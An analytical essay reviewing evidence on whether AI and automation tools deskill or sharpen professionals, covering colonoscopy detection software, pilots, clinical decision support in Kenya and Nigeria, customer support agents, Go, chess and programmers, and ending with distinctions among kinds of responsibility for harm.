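Professionals can override a tool well only if they can do the task without it. Bainbridge expected that ability to fade in people who spend their days monitoring a machine. Deskilling is a lasting fall in a professional's unaided performance, caused by working with the tool. To demonstrate it, researchers have to show that performance fell, that the fall lasted and that the tool caused it.

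*Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, a paper on lung procedures, defines deskilling more narrowly, as a decline in doctors' existing skills caused by less independent practice. The remedy depends on the cause, since more practice should help a doctor who is rusty but may do little for one who has stopped looking carefully.

### Lower scores without lost skill

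Suppose a doctor finds precancerous growths in 30 of every 100 colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. Her hospital then introduces software that marks possible growths on the screen. A year later, she finds growths in 24 of every 100 patients when the software is off. She may have lost skill, or she may be making less effort because she has got used to the help. If she is only making less effort, she should do as well as before once she has a reason to try, such as a test she knows about, but until then her patients are no better off than if she had lost the skill.

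Her patients may also have changed. In the Polish study described below, doctors found growths in 14.8% of patients under 60 and 35.6% of older patients. At those rates, if a clinic's share of older patients drops from 60% to 40%, its overall detection rate will fall from 27.3% to 23.1%, even if every doctor is as good as before. Researchers can rule this out by testing doctors on comparable recorded cases before and after.

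A trainee who has always worked with the software may search poorly without it because she never learned how, rather than because she lost the skill. Her own record would show no decline, so the problem would appear only in a comparison with doctors who trained without the software. It calls for better teaching rather than refresher practice.

### Fewer growths found in Poland

The best-known evidence of deskilling in medicine comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). They measured the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into bowel cancer. Doctors with a higher rate prevent more cancers.

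In late 2021, four Polish centers introduced ENDO-AID, Olympus's image-detection software, as part of a randomized trial. The equipment switched the software on automatically on some days and off on others, so doctors had to work with the marks on the screen on AI days but didn't have to act on them. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. They left out each center's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction, when doctors were getting used to the system.

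Before the software arrived, doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterward, when working without it, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 184 of those 648 patients, or 39 more. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

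The study took place within a randomized trial, but its before-and-after comparison was not randomized, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed to the result. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening program on January 1, 2022, which freed the centers to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that doctors might have found fewer adenomas simply because they were tired or hurried. A record of how long doctors spent examining the bowel would help test this, but Zhou (2025) pointed out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the study has none.

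Zhou's major concern was that patients in the two periods might have differed. Those in the second period were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the odds ratio, from 0.70 to 0.69. Other differences could remain. For example, the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of patients, and people from a long waiting list may not resemble a clinic's usual patients.

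### Skill, habit or a busy winter

Detection was also low when the software was on. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients on AI days, compared with 28.4% before the software arrived, a difference that chance could explain. In an earlier randomized trial, the same system raised detection by about a fifth. If the Polish doctors had worked as well as before on AI days and gained that much from the software, they would have reached about 34%. It therefore seems unlikely that they slackened only when the software was off. A heavier workload, different patients or a general decline in searching could each have lowered detection on both kinds of day. But the 34% estimate may be too high, because these tools often help less in routine practice than in trials. At Zhou's hospital, which tried a different system, doctors found adenomas in 40.1% of patients with it and 41.8% without.

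Lack of practice is also an unlikely cause. In the second period, the doctors did 648 of their 1,382 colonoscopies without AI, not many fewer than they did without it in the first. Osmani doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months and thought they might have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was marking the image. Doctors who have learned to wait for the marks might keep waiting when the AI is off. But the experiment measured eye movements with the AI on, so it doesn't show that the habit carries over to colonoscopies without it.

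The effect on patients' health is unclear too. Doctors found about 0.06 advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per colonoscopy in both periods. They found six cancers in the first period and eight in the second. Detection fell most at the two centers with the highest starting rates, one of which dropped 12.1 percentage points from 39.7%. Some of that fall may be a return to normal after an unusually good three months.

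The study also left out sessile serrated lesions, which look different from ordinary adenomas and take more effort to detect. In their reply to published letters, the researchers agreed that the loss might be greater for these lesions. They described their work as "hypothesis-generating" and called for trials to find out whether the effect is real.

If doctors lose skill by using detection software, that would complicate earlier research. Trials of the software usually compare colonoscopies with and without it. If the doctors in the comparison group use it at other times and have become worse without it, the trial will exaggerate its benefit. Zhou replied that this is hard to judge without knowing, for each trial, whether those doctors had used such tools.

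### No decline in Japan or Norway

In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed doctors at one Japanese center from 2021 through 2023. Doctors had detection software in only half of the examination rooms, and the center divided patients equally between rooms with and without it. The researchers then matched patients with similar recorded characteristics, leaving 2,356 colonoscopies with the software and 2,356 without it. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 doctors took part.

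Detection without the software did not decline. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the software was introduced later improved even when working without it. Those who started below 25% showed no significant change. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), called the results reassuring but noted that the study covered a single center, included no beginners and had developers of the software on its team.

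Doctors could have improved over three years for other reasons, such as experience. If the software reduced their skill but experience increased it more, their unaided detection would still rise. The study had no group of doctors who never used the software, so it can't separate the software's effect from that of experience or other causes.

The groups may also have differed despite the matching. A letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), notes that doctors found more than twice as many invasive cancers in the group without the software, as well as more large adenomas. It suggests that the software distracts doctors with tiny growths. But if both groups had the same number of cancers, doctors using the software must have missed more than half of theirs, which is hard to believe. Perhaps the patients examined without the software were sicker.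 That would make unaided detection look better than it was, but would hide a decline over time only if the imbalance grew.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial of what happens after the software is taken away. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of GI Genius, another detection system. Doctors had to switch it on themselves, and were advised to do so while withdrawing the camera, when they do most of the searching. The researchers measured the share of patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more.

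| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly better or worse afterward than before. The rise among the less experienced doctors almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each colonoscopy. Three of these less experienced doctors had started with below-average rates for their group and did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

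This is weaker evidence against the Polish result than it appears. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors' before-and-after comparison includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Also, the Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline could disappear once the software is gone. The experienced Norwegians did about 170 colonoscopies each in the last phase, so a dip in the first few days might not have shown in the average. A brief dip would not count as deskilling, which has to last, but it would still affect patients on the day the software fails.

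### What a better study would do

Budzyń and colleagues recommend randomized crossover trials, in which the same doctors work both with and without the tool for set periods. Researchers could also give the software to centers in random order and use those still waiting for it as a comparison group. A workload increase like the one in Poland would then affect both groups.

The researchers would need to measure doctors' unaided detection before the software is introduced, during the period when they use it, and for several months after its removal. They should also record how long each examination takes. Testing doctors on recorded examinations with known growths would control for differences between patients. If some tests were announced and others hidden among routine work, a doctor who did well only on the announced ones would have a problem with effort rather than skill.

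Such a study would need about 800 colonoscopies in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 22%. For a fall to 25%, it would need about 3,400 in each period, and more if researchers allowed for differences between doctors.

None of these studies shows what happens when a hospital requires AI for every colonoscopy over several years. The arrangements in Poland and Japan ensured that doctors still did many examinations without it. A full requirement would end that unaided practice, while doctors who worried about their skills could switch off an optional tool. A trial could compare the two by randomly assigning centers to compulsory or optional use.

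### What pilots keep and what they lose

Some piloting skills fade faster than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator and controlled how much automation the pilots could use at each stage. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, mostly in aircraft with a flight management computer. Only two said they ever practiced with the autopilot and flight director both off, and none practiced navigating by radio beacon without the computer's route.

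The pilots' hand control was mostly intact. While arriving at the airport, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude in 1 of 48 cases with the autopilot and 5 of 48 when flying by hand, a difference that may be due to chance. They had more trouble when they had to abandon a landing and climb away. During that maneuver, partial automation was harder to handle than almost none. They missed the assigned speed by more than 10 knots in 12 of 32 cases with the flight director and automatic engine power on but the autopilot off, and in only 2 of 32 with the flight director off too.

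The pilots had more frequent and more serious problems when they had to do the mental work the computer usually does. Without the flight management computer, they strayed from their assigned altitude in 5 of 32 cases, by an average of 4,686 feet. They also had difficulty keeping track of their position, deciding what to do next, and recognizing failed instruments when the researchers had secretly disabled the warnings.

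Pilots reported thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on and 7% of the time when flying with the least automation. Their performance on the mental tasks was associated with how often their thoughts strayed during automated flight. Casner and colleagues concluded that pilots may keep these skills if they pay close enough attention to what the automation is doing.

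The study tested the pilots only once, so it can't show how much any of them had declined. The difference between their manual and mental skills may also partly reflect practice, since most of them sometimes flew with the autopilot off but none practiced the old method of navigation. However, a 1971 experiment supports the same distinction. Researchers trained pilots, stopped them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots' manual control remained good, but they had forgotten many of the procedures. Because they had stopped flying altogether, the experiment shows the effect of inactivity rather than automation.

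Hand-flying skill can still suffer when pilots rarely use it. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hörmann, 2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on an instrument approach flown by hand, without a flight director. Recent practice predicted their performance better than total flying experience or years since flight school. *Stirring the Pot*, a related study, found that the link with recent practice was especially strong among long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month.

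This doesn't contradict Casner's results, because a pilot can stay within 300 feet of an assigned altitude and still fly an approach less precisely than before. But the evidence doesn't fully support the subtitle of Haslbeck and Hörmann's paper, which blames automation for eroding pilots' skills. Long-haul pilots would get little landing practice even without an autopilot, because they spend most of their hours at cruising altitude.

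Practice also depends on the airline. In the 2025 airline survey described earlier, respondents complained of bans on manual flying and a fear of flight data monitoring. Halldale also reports a comment that less experienced pilots practice least, although they have the most to gain. About 30% of respondents admitted knowing little about how well their own pilots could fly by hand.

Sunjoo Advani, whose company ran the survey, also described data from one airline outside Europe, where 25% to 30% of pilots used a significant amount of rudder after switching off the autopilot on approach. He considered this poor technique even when the landing was acceptable. Without earlier data on the same pilots, nobody can tell whether they had lost the skill or never learned it properly.

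### Why a better checker can leave weaker staff

Skill can decline even if nobody is careless. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how an organization that makes sensible decisions can let its staff's skill decline because its software has improved. In the model, people and an automated checker look for errors together. The organization pays to keep its staff skilled, and the checker sometimes stops working.

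The chance of catching an error depends on the total evidence available, E. People without special training supply 0.25 units, skill adds more, and a working checker adds more again. If the organization accepts false alarms on 5% of correct work, the share of errors it catches is Φ(√E − 1.645), where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x. With 7.62 units of evidence, for example, √E is 2.76, so the organization catches Φ(1.115), or 86.8%, of errors.

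Extra evidence helps less the more of it there already is. Suppose the staff's skill is worth 2 units and training would raise it to 3. With a checker worth 2.25 units, the training would increase detection by about 7.5 percentage points. With a checker worth 16 units, it would increase detection by only about 0.1 points, because the checker already catches nearly everything.

Skill also fades by 15% in each period, though the model doesn't specify how long a period is. The organization can replace lost skill through training or by having people do some of the work themselves, but both cost money. The organization weighs these costs against the harm from missed errors, including those it expects to miss when the checker fails. A better checker makes skill less valuable most of the time, so the organization pays for less of it. The table shows three such organizations after the checker has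 worked for a long time without interruption.

| | Weakest checker | Middle checker | Strongest checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence from the checker | 2.25 | 6.25 | 16 |
| Evidence from staff skill | 5.12 | 2.46 | 0.48 |
| Share of routine work kept for practice | 100% | 31% | 0% |
| Errors caught while the checker works | 86.8% | 91.1% | 99.3% |
| Errors caught when it first fails | 75.0% | 50.0% | 21.5% |
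| Errors caught ten periods later | 77.8% | 74.6% | 71.5% |

The organization with the strongest checker performs best until the checker fails, then performs worst. It immediately starts to rebuild its staff's skill and has nearly caught up after ten periods, but this recovery helps little if the most serious errors come early.

Letting skill decline may still be the right choice. In the model, the checker is out of service 20% of the time. Over the long run, the organization with the strongest checker misses 88 of every 1,000 errors, while the one with the weakest misses 150. But about 83 of those 88 misses happen while the checker is out of service. The comparison assumes that errors are equally common whether or not the checker is working. If the same system change disabled the checker and introduced new errors, the strongest checker's advantage would shrink.

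Planning to retrain people after a failure doesn't protect decisions made before the training takes effect. In a separate example, Gan and Gan assume that skill fades by 10% per period and that new training starts to help four periods after the checker fails. The last decision before the training helps comes three periods after the failure. To have 1 unit of skill left by then, the organization must have 1 ÷ 0.9³, or about 1.37 units, when the checker fails.

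An organization could also require staff to keep a minimum level of skill, such as enough to catch half of all errors whenever the checker fails. In the model, this would not raise costs with the two weaker checkers, because the staff already have that much skill, but it would raise them by about 15% with the strongest. Accepting a false alarm rate of 20% instead of 5% during a failure would increase first detection in the organization with the strongest checker from 21.5% to 50.6%, though staff would also stop a fifth of the correct work.

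Gan and Gan describe all of these figures as "illustrative, not estimated". They assume that the person and the checker contribute separate evidence, that the organization notices a failure immediately and that its managers foresee how skill will fade. They leave out automation bias. They also assume that the organization bears all the harm from its errors. If it bore only 30% of the harm, an organization with the middle checker would keep so little skill that it would catch 23% of errors when the checker first failed, instead of 50%.

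The prediction could also be wrong for some tools. If a tool gives experts information that only they can interpret, it may make their skill more valuable and give employers a reason to invest more in that skill. Cheap and effective training could prevent the decline. Gan and Gan cite the Polish colonoscopy study as evidence that unaided performance can fall, but neither that study nor the research on pilots tests their explanation. The Polish doctors did not lose much practice, and their decline appeared within months.

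### Which skills are worth keeping

Some skills can fade without much harm. A court clerk who can no longer add up a pretrial risk score from memory can use the printed table when the software is down. A doctor who needs AI to find polyps could postpone a routine colonoscopy until the AI is working again, but a pilot can't postpone a landing. Gan and Gan similarly argue that an organization needs little or no reserve of human skill if it can safely wait, suspend the service, get outside help in time or use a second checker.

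Losing one skill may also give people time to improve another. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the Polish study, call this "skill reallocation". With software watching for polyps, a doctor might spend less effort scanning each image and more on exposing the whole surface of the bowel. Her unaided detection could then fall while her patients received better care. They compare this to using calculators and autopilot, and consider it unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the automation is absent, impaired or misleading. The argument is reasonable, but the Polish study did not measure the doctors' other skills, so it can't show that those improved.

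Misleading output is the hardest of these problems because it comes without warning. A hospital knows when its detection software breaks down and can reschedule patients. But when the software misses a polyp, the screen looks the same as it does for a healthy patient, and only a doctor who can still search unaided might notice. A hospital that relies on the doctor to catch these misses therefore needs that skill every day, even if the software never breaks down.

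For other tasks, it is less clear which skill a person needs to check the tool's work. In the Shenzhen court described earlier, a language model drafts the reasons for a decision and the judge revises them. A judge who stops writing reasons may lose only speed at drafting, which the court can do without. But if working out the reasons is how she notices that her first decision was wrong, she may also lose the ability to check the draft. To find out, the court could have judges regularly write some decisions without the model. Experienced colleagues could then assess the reasoning without knowing which tools the judge usually uses.

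## Gaining skill

Working with a tool can also make a professional better at the task. The tool has improved their judgment if they later perform better without it than they would have if they had never used it. Better results while using the tool don't show this, because they may disappear when the professional works without it.

The doctor in the earlier sepsis example found 35 of 50 cases alone and 40 with a tool. Suppose her hospital tests her without the tool a year later. If she finds 38 cases, and similar colleagues who never had the tool still find 35, the tool has improved her judgment. If she finds 35, it helped only while she was using it, and if she finds 30, she may have lost skill. She could still score 40 with the tool whichever of these happened.

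People also improve with experience, so the comparison with colleagues who work without the tool is necessary. The gains in unaided detection in the Japanese colonoscopy study therefore don't show that the software taught doctors anything. The comparison can also show that a tool slows learning, as when a trainee goes from 10 cases to 25 while working with the tool but similar trainees without it reach 35.

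### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi where patients usually see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised internship rather than a medical degree. In February 2024, Penda introduced AI Consult, which used a language model to comment on a patient's record when the clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits and often did not act on correct advice (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*).

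Penda therefore rebuilt the tool to run in the background on every visit. When a clinician completes part of the record, such as the diagnosis, GPT-4o reviews it and returns a color in under three seconds on average. Green means no concern, and yellow offers advice that the clinician can ignore. Red signals a serious concern and opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but they can leave the plan as it is without giving a reason.

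From late January to mid-April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a random half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study covered 39,849 visits, and independent physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated the records of a random sample of 5,666. From March onward, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval, 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). Based on the study's other figures, diagnostic errors occurred in roughly 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in roughly 49% with it and 57% without it.

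The ratings were very imprecise, since two physicians who read the same record often disagreed about whether it contained an error. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis. Several of the researchers work for Penda.

Running the tool on every visit had little effect at first. Between 35% and 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, about the same as among the other clinicians, for whom the software ran invisibly. Penda then made the alerts faster, coached the clinicians, and showed each of them how often they left alerts unresolved compared with their peers. Their share fell to 20%, while the other group's stayed at 40%. The technical fixes and the social pressure overlapped, so it is unclear from the study which mattered more. But clinicians could see from the rankings that their managers were tracking their responses, which made the tool more of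 a practical requirement than the pop-up alone did.

### First drafts before any advice

Penda's data are a partial test of sharpening, because the first color reflects what clinicians wrote before they saw any advice on that part of the record. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits with at least one red part at first review fell from 45% to 35% during the study. Among those without it, the share stayed between 45% and 50%. Ordinary experience alone doesn't explain the difference, because both groups gained it over those weeks. Korom and colleagues concluded that the tool was training clinicians to avoid common mistakes.

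Advice on one part of the record might have improved a later part of the same visit. For example, a pop-up about the patient's history could lead to a better first diagnosis. But the researchers saw the same decline in red alerts when they looked only at the history, so this can't fully explain the decline.

The possibility that clinicians learned to satisfy the software is harder to rule out. GPT-4o chose the colors and was instructed to return red when vital signs were missing. Clinicians with the tool also wrote longer notes. The colors were somewhat related to quality, since physicians found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits where the diagnosis ended red and 21% of those where it ended green. But the physicians rated only the final records, not the first drafts.

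Penda also never took the tool away from these clinicians during the study. Someone who expects a pop-up may take more care to avoid it, then relax once the pop-ups stop. The first drafts are encouraging evidence that clinicians' work improved even before they received advice, but they don't show that the improvement would last without the tool.

### Better decisions, similar outcomes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI Consult helped patients. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. It was cluster-randomized, meaning that the 103 clinicians were randomly assigned to have the tool or not, and each patient's group depended on the clinician they saw. The tool again used GPT-4o and ran automatically, but the trial added no incentives or enforcement to make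 clinicians use the tool's advice.

An expert panel reviewed 2,000 visits and gave better ratings to the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes of clinicians with the tool. The odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high for each of the three. But treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

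Both results can be true because most of these patients get better even if the clinician makes a mistake. Suppose treatment fails for 20 of every 1,000 patients, and better decisions could have prevented 5 of those failures. If the tool corrects one in five of the decisions that caused them, it prevents one failure per 1,000 patients. A trial would need about 300,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. This trial had fewer than 5,000 in each group, enough to detect a halving of the failure rate.

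The raw percentages may also be misleading. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, although the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The difference between the groups probably changed direction because their patients were distributed differently across the clinics. One clinic had 23% of the patients in the tool group but 9% of the others. If failures were more common there, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was.

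Some improvements in care would not show up within two weeks. Avoiding an unnecessary antibiotic may not make a patient feel better, and untreated high blood pressure can take years to cause harm. Clinicians also ignored much of the advice. In 1,000 visits with red alerts, the panel considered 92% of the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5% of visits and partly in 57.3%.

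This trial also did not test clinicians after removing the tool, but it may have made such a test possible. It began four days after Penda's earlier rollout ended, in the same network and with a new random assignment, so some clinicians in the group without the tool had probably used it for weeks. If they had learned from it, the trial would have underestimated the tool's benefit. Comparing their first drafts with those of colleagues who had never used the tool would be close to a direct test of sharpening.

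### What a written record leaves out

The reviewers in both Kenyan studies judged care mainly from records, so they could not see what a clinician had overlooked or failed to write down. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* by having a physician examine the same patients. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, 21 community health workers saw 660 patients in the first half of 2025. They had to draft a care plan and submit it to a language model for feedback, but could ignore the feedback when revising the plan. An on-site physician then examined and treated each patient, and later rated the draft and the revision without being told which was which.

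In 95% of visits, the health workers said the tool helped them provide better care, and in 54% they changed their prescriptions. But the physicians found errors in 64% of the first drafts and in almost as many of the revised plans. The share of plans with a missing medication fell by 2.5 percentage points from 38%, while tests that the physicians considered unhelpful rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients.

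Academic physicians who only read the notes saw more benefit from the feedback. They reviewed 59 patients, chosen because the on-site physician had rated the first plan as especially harmful or the two plans as very different. By the academics' assessment, the feedback reduced the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points, while the on-site physicians found a drop of only 4 points for the same patients, which could be due to chance. Perhaps the feedback improved the notes more than the care. But the academics had more training, and much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, so they may have been right to give more weight to long-term risks.

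The model suggested nearly four changes per patient. Of these, 53% would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the on-site physician's, and 35% would have moved it further away. The health workers adopted about a third of the suggestions, and 58% of those brought their plans closer to the physician's, only slightly more than the 53% expected if they had chosen at random.

These results suggest that the Kenyan ratings may overstate the improvement in care, though the staff, clinics and software differed. They don't show whether a tool can improve judgment, because Abaluck and colleagues compared two plans for the same patient rather than early first drafts with later ones. But people are unlikely to learn much from advice if they can't tell when it is good.

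### Support agents during an outage

The clearest workplace test of whether AI tools sharpen workers' skills comes from customer support, where the software sometimes failed. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied agents who received suggested replies from a language model. The model was in use from 2020 and was far weaker than those of late 2026. Agents could ignore the suggestions and followed a little over a third of them. While the software was working, they finished chats about 10% to 15% faster than before they had it.

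Agents who had used the tool for three months remained faster than before during outages, which lasted from a few minutes to a few hours. This suggests that they had not merely been copying good replies. Those who had used it for only a month were hardly faster than before when it failed. The lasting improvement appeared among agents who had followed many suggestions from the start, but not among those who usually ignored them. The researchers suggest that agents learned by trying a new phrase and seeing how the customer reacted.

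Outages were rare and may not have been random, so the chats during them may have been unusual. The researchers could measure only how long those chats lasted, not whether the agents solved the problem. The agents who followed many suggestions may also have already been keener to learn. Still, this evidence comes closer to meeting the definition of sharpening than the Kenyan drafts do, because the agents were working without the tool.

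The best agents had less to gain, and their resolution rates and customer ratings fell slightly even when the tool was working. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a randomized experiment at Alibaba. Agents with the lowest initial ratings improved most, while the ratings of the top-rated agents fell and their customers were more likely to return with the same problem. The experiment did not test what agents had learned.

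### Go players and chess players

Professional Go players study with software but play their matches without it, so their moves show unaided performance. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 5.8 million moves from 1950 to 2021. It used a superhuman program, KataGo, to estimate how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning compared with the program's choice. The quality of play had changed little in 66 years, then rose sharply after superhuman programs appeared in 2016 and 2017.

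The players seem to have learned something more general than a list of good moves or the programs' usual openings. Quality improved even among the roughly 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and among replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's line. It also improved after move 20, by which point 99% of games had reached a sequence of moves that no earlier game in the data contained. The moves that first made a game differ from all earlier ones improved nearly twice as much as other moves.

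The study covered only the first 60 moves of each game. It had no comparison group of professionals without access to the programs, so other changes in those years could have contributed. The programs are the most likely cause because the rise came suddenly after a long flat period, but the study can't show which way of practicing with them worked.

*Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*, by Poulidis, Ge and colleagues in INSEAD Knowledge, describes a chess experiment that compared two kinds of advice. About 300 players from 55 countries, including 36 with master titles, played some games without help. In others, software either showed them the best move at critical moments or only warned them that the moment was critical. The recommended move improved the immediate decision more, but players then made more mistakes and took longer over their next moves. One participant said, "I got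 lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating." After a warning, players' next moves improved.

Laziness may not be the only cause. The best move for a strong program can lead to a position that a weaker player doesn't know how to handle, a problem that *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026) also studied in chess. Whatever the cause, both kinds of help were better overall than none. Expert players got more than 70% of the benefit of a recommended move from the warning alone, while weaker players got less from warnings. The experiment measured these effects within a game and did not test whether anyone played better afterward.

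### Programmers learning a new library

Beginners may have the most to lose, because they have yet to build the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. A randomly chosen half had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution, and the researchers encouraged them to use it. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a person most needs to check an AI's work. The assistant did not save a significant amount of time.

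Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the participants who had the assistant by how they used it.

| How participants used the assistant | Participants | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked it to write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then let it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
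| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

Programmers who asked the AI for explanations scored about as well as those without AI, or better. But the groups were tiny, and participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who wanted to understand the library may have both asked more questions and studied harder. The programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to solve them alone, which probably taught them how to find them. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so the experiment shows slower learning over about an hour but doesn't establish a lasting loss.

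Programmers' own accounts are consistent with this. Most people interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), a study of junior developers, said learning through AI was shallower than learning by research and trial and error. A survey in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) suggests that engineers now learn new programming languages less thoroughly but get better at designing software and directing AI agents.

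Other learners have done better with AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) randomly gave some undergraduates access to AI while they studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay. Those students scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test taken without AI, enough to move an average student to about the 61st percentile, and the advantage was still there a week later. The quality of their essays changed little. The results may differ from those for the programmers because the students were trying to learn a topic, while the programmers were told to finish as fast as they could.

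### When a tool teaches

Trying a task before seeing the advice seems to help people gain skill, though the evidence is weak. AI Consult comments on what clinicians have already written, and the programmers who had to solve their own errors learned more than those with the assistant. But the support agents learned by following suggestions, and the two programmers with the highest average score let the assistant write the code first. The trial in which physicians answered before or after seeing GPT-4's analysis found no clear difference in their final scores and did not test learning.

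Quick feedback has somewhat broader support, though none of these studies varied its speed. A support agent sees the customer's reply within moments, and a Go player can have a program evaluate every move after a game. The health workers in Nigeria also got an immediate response, but it was only the model's opinion, and much of it was poor. They did not learn from the exercise whether the patient recovered. Fast feedback is useful only if it is usually right. Bail judges can't get such feedback on their decisions to jail defendants.

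There is better evidence for advice that makes people think instead of doing the thinking for them. The chess experiment compared the two directly, and the programmers who asked for explanations fit this pattern. But the chess experiment measured only the next few moves, and the programmers chose their own approach. Among the support agents, however, those who followed the most suggestions learned the most. Copying may teach people something if they can see why it works, as when an angry customer calms down.

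None of these studies compared learning under required and optional use, and none involved pilots, police officers or judges. A requirement could help reluctant staff learn by giving them feedback they would not have asked for, as AI Consult did when it began to run on every visit. It could also hinder learning if it showed them the answer before they had thought about the case. Penda could test this by assigning some clinicians to the on-request version and others to the automatic one, then turning both off for a few weeks and having physicians rate the clinicians' unaided work.

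## Who answers for the decision

When a required tool gives bad advice and a patient suffers, people ask who is responsible. They may mean who caused the harm, who did wrong, who has to pay or who has to explain, and each question can have a different answer.

### One harmed patient

In a hypothetical case, a hospital requires its doctors to give intravenous fluids to every patient its sepsis tool flags, unless they write down a reason not to. A doctor gives the fluids to a flagged patient who has failing kidneys. The fluid builds up in his lungs, and he spends a week in intensive care.

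*Causal responsibility* means having contributed to the outcome. The doctor contributed by ordering the fluids, the managers by writing the rule, and the supplier by selling software that raised the flag. The nurse who set up the drip contributed too, though hardly anyone would criticize him for it.

*Blame* is the judgment that someone acted wrongly. The doctor deserves some blame if the notes mentioned the patient's kidneys and she had time to read them. If the hospital gave her two minutes per patient, its managers deserve more.

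*Legal liability* means that a court can make a person or organization pay compensation or face another penalty. Someone who sues for negligence in the United States generally has to prove a duty of care, a breach of it, a causal link, a close enough connection to the injury, and damages (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*). A hospital may have to pay for its doctor's negligence even if its managers did nothing wrong.

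*Accountability* is the duty to explain a decision and bear the consequences if it was wrong. The doctor may have to justify her order to an inquiry even if the hospital pays the patient and nobody thinks badly of her.

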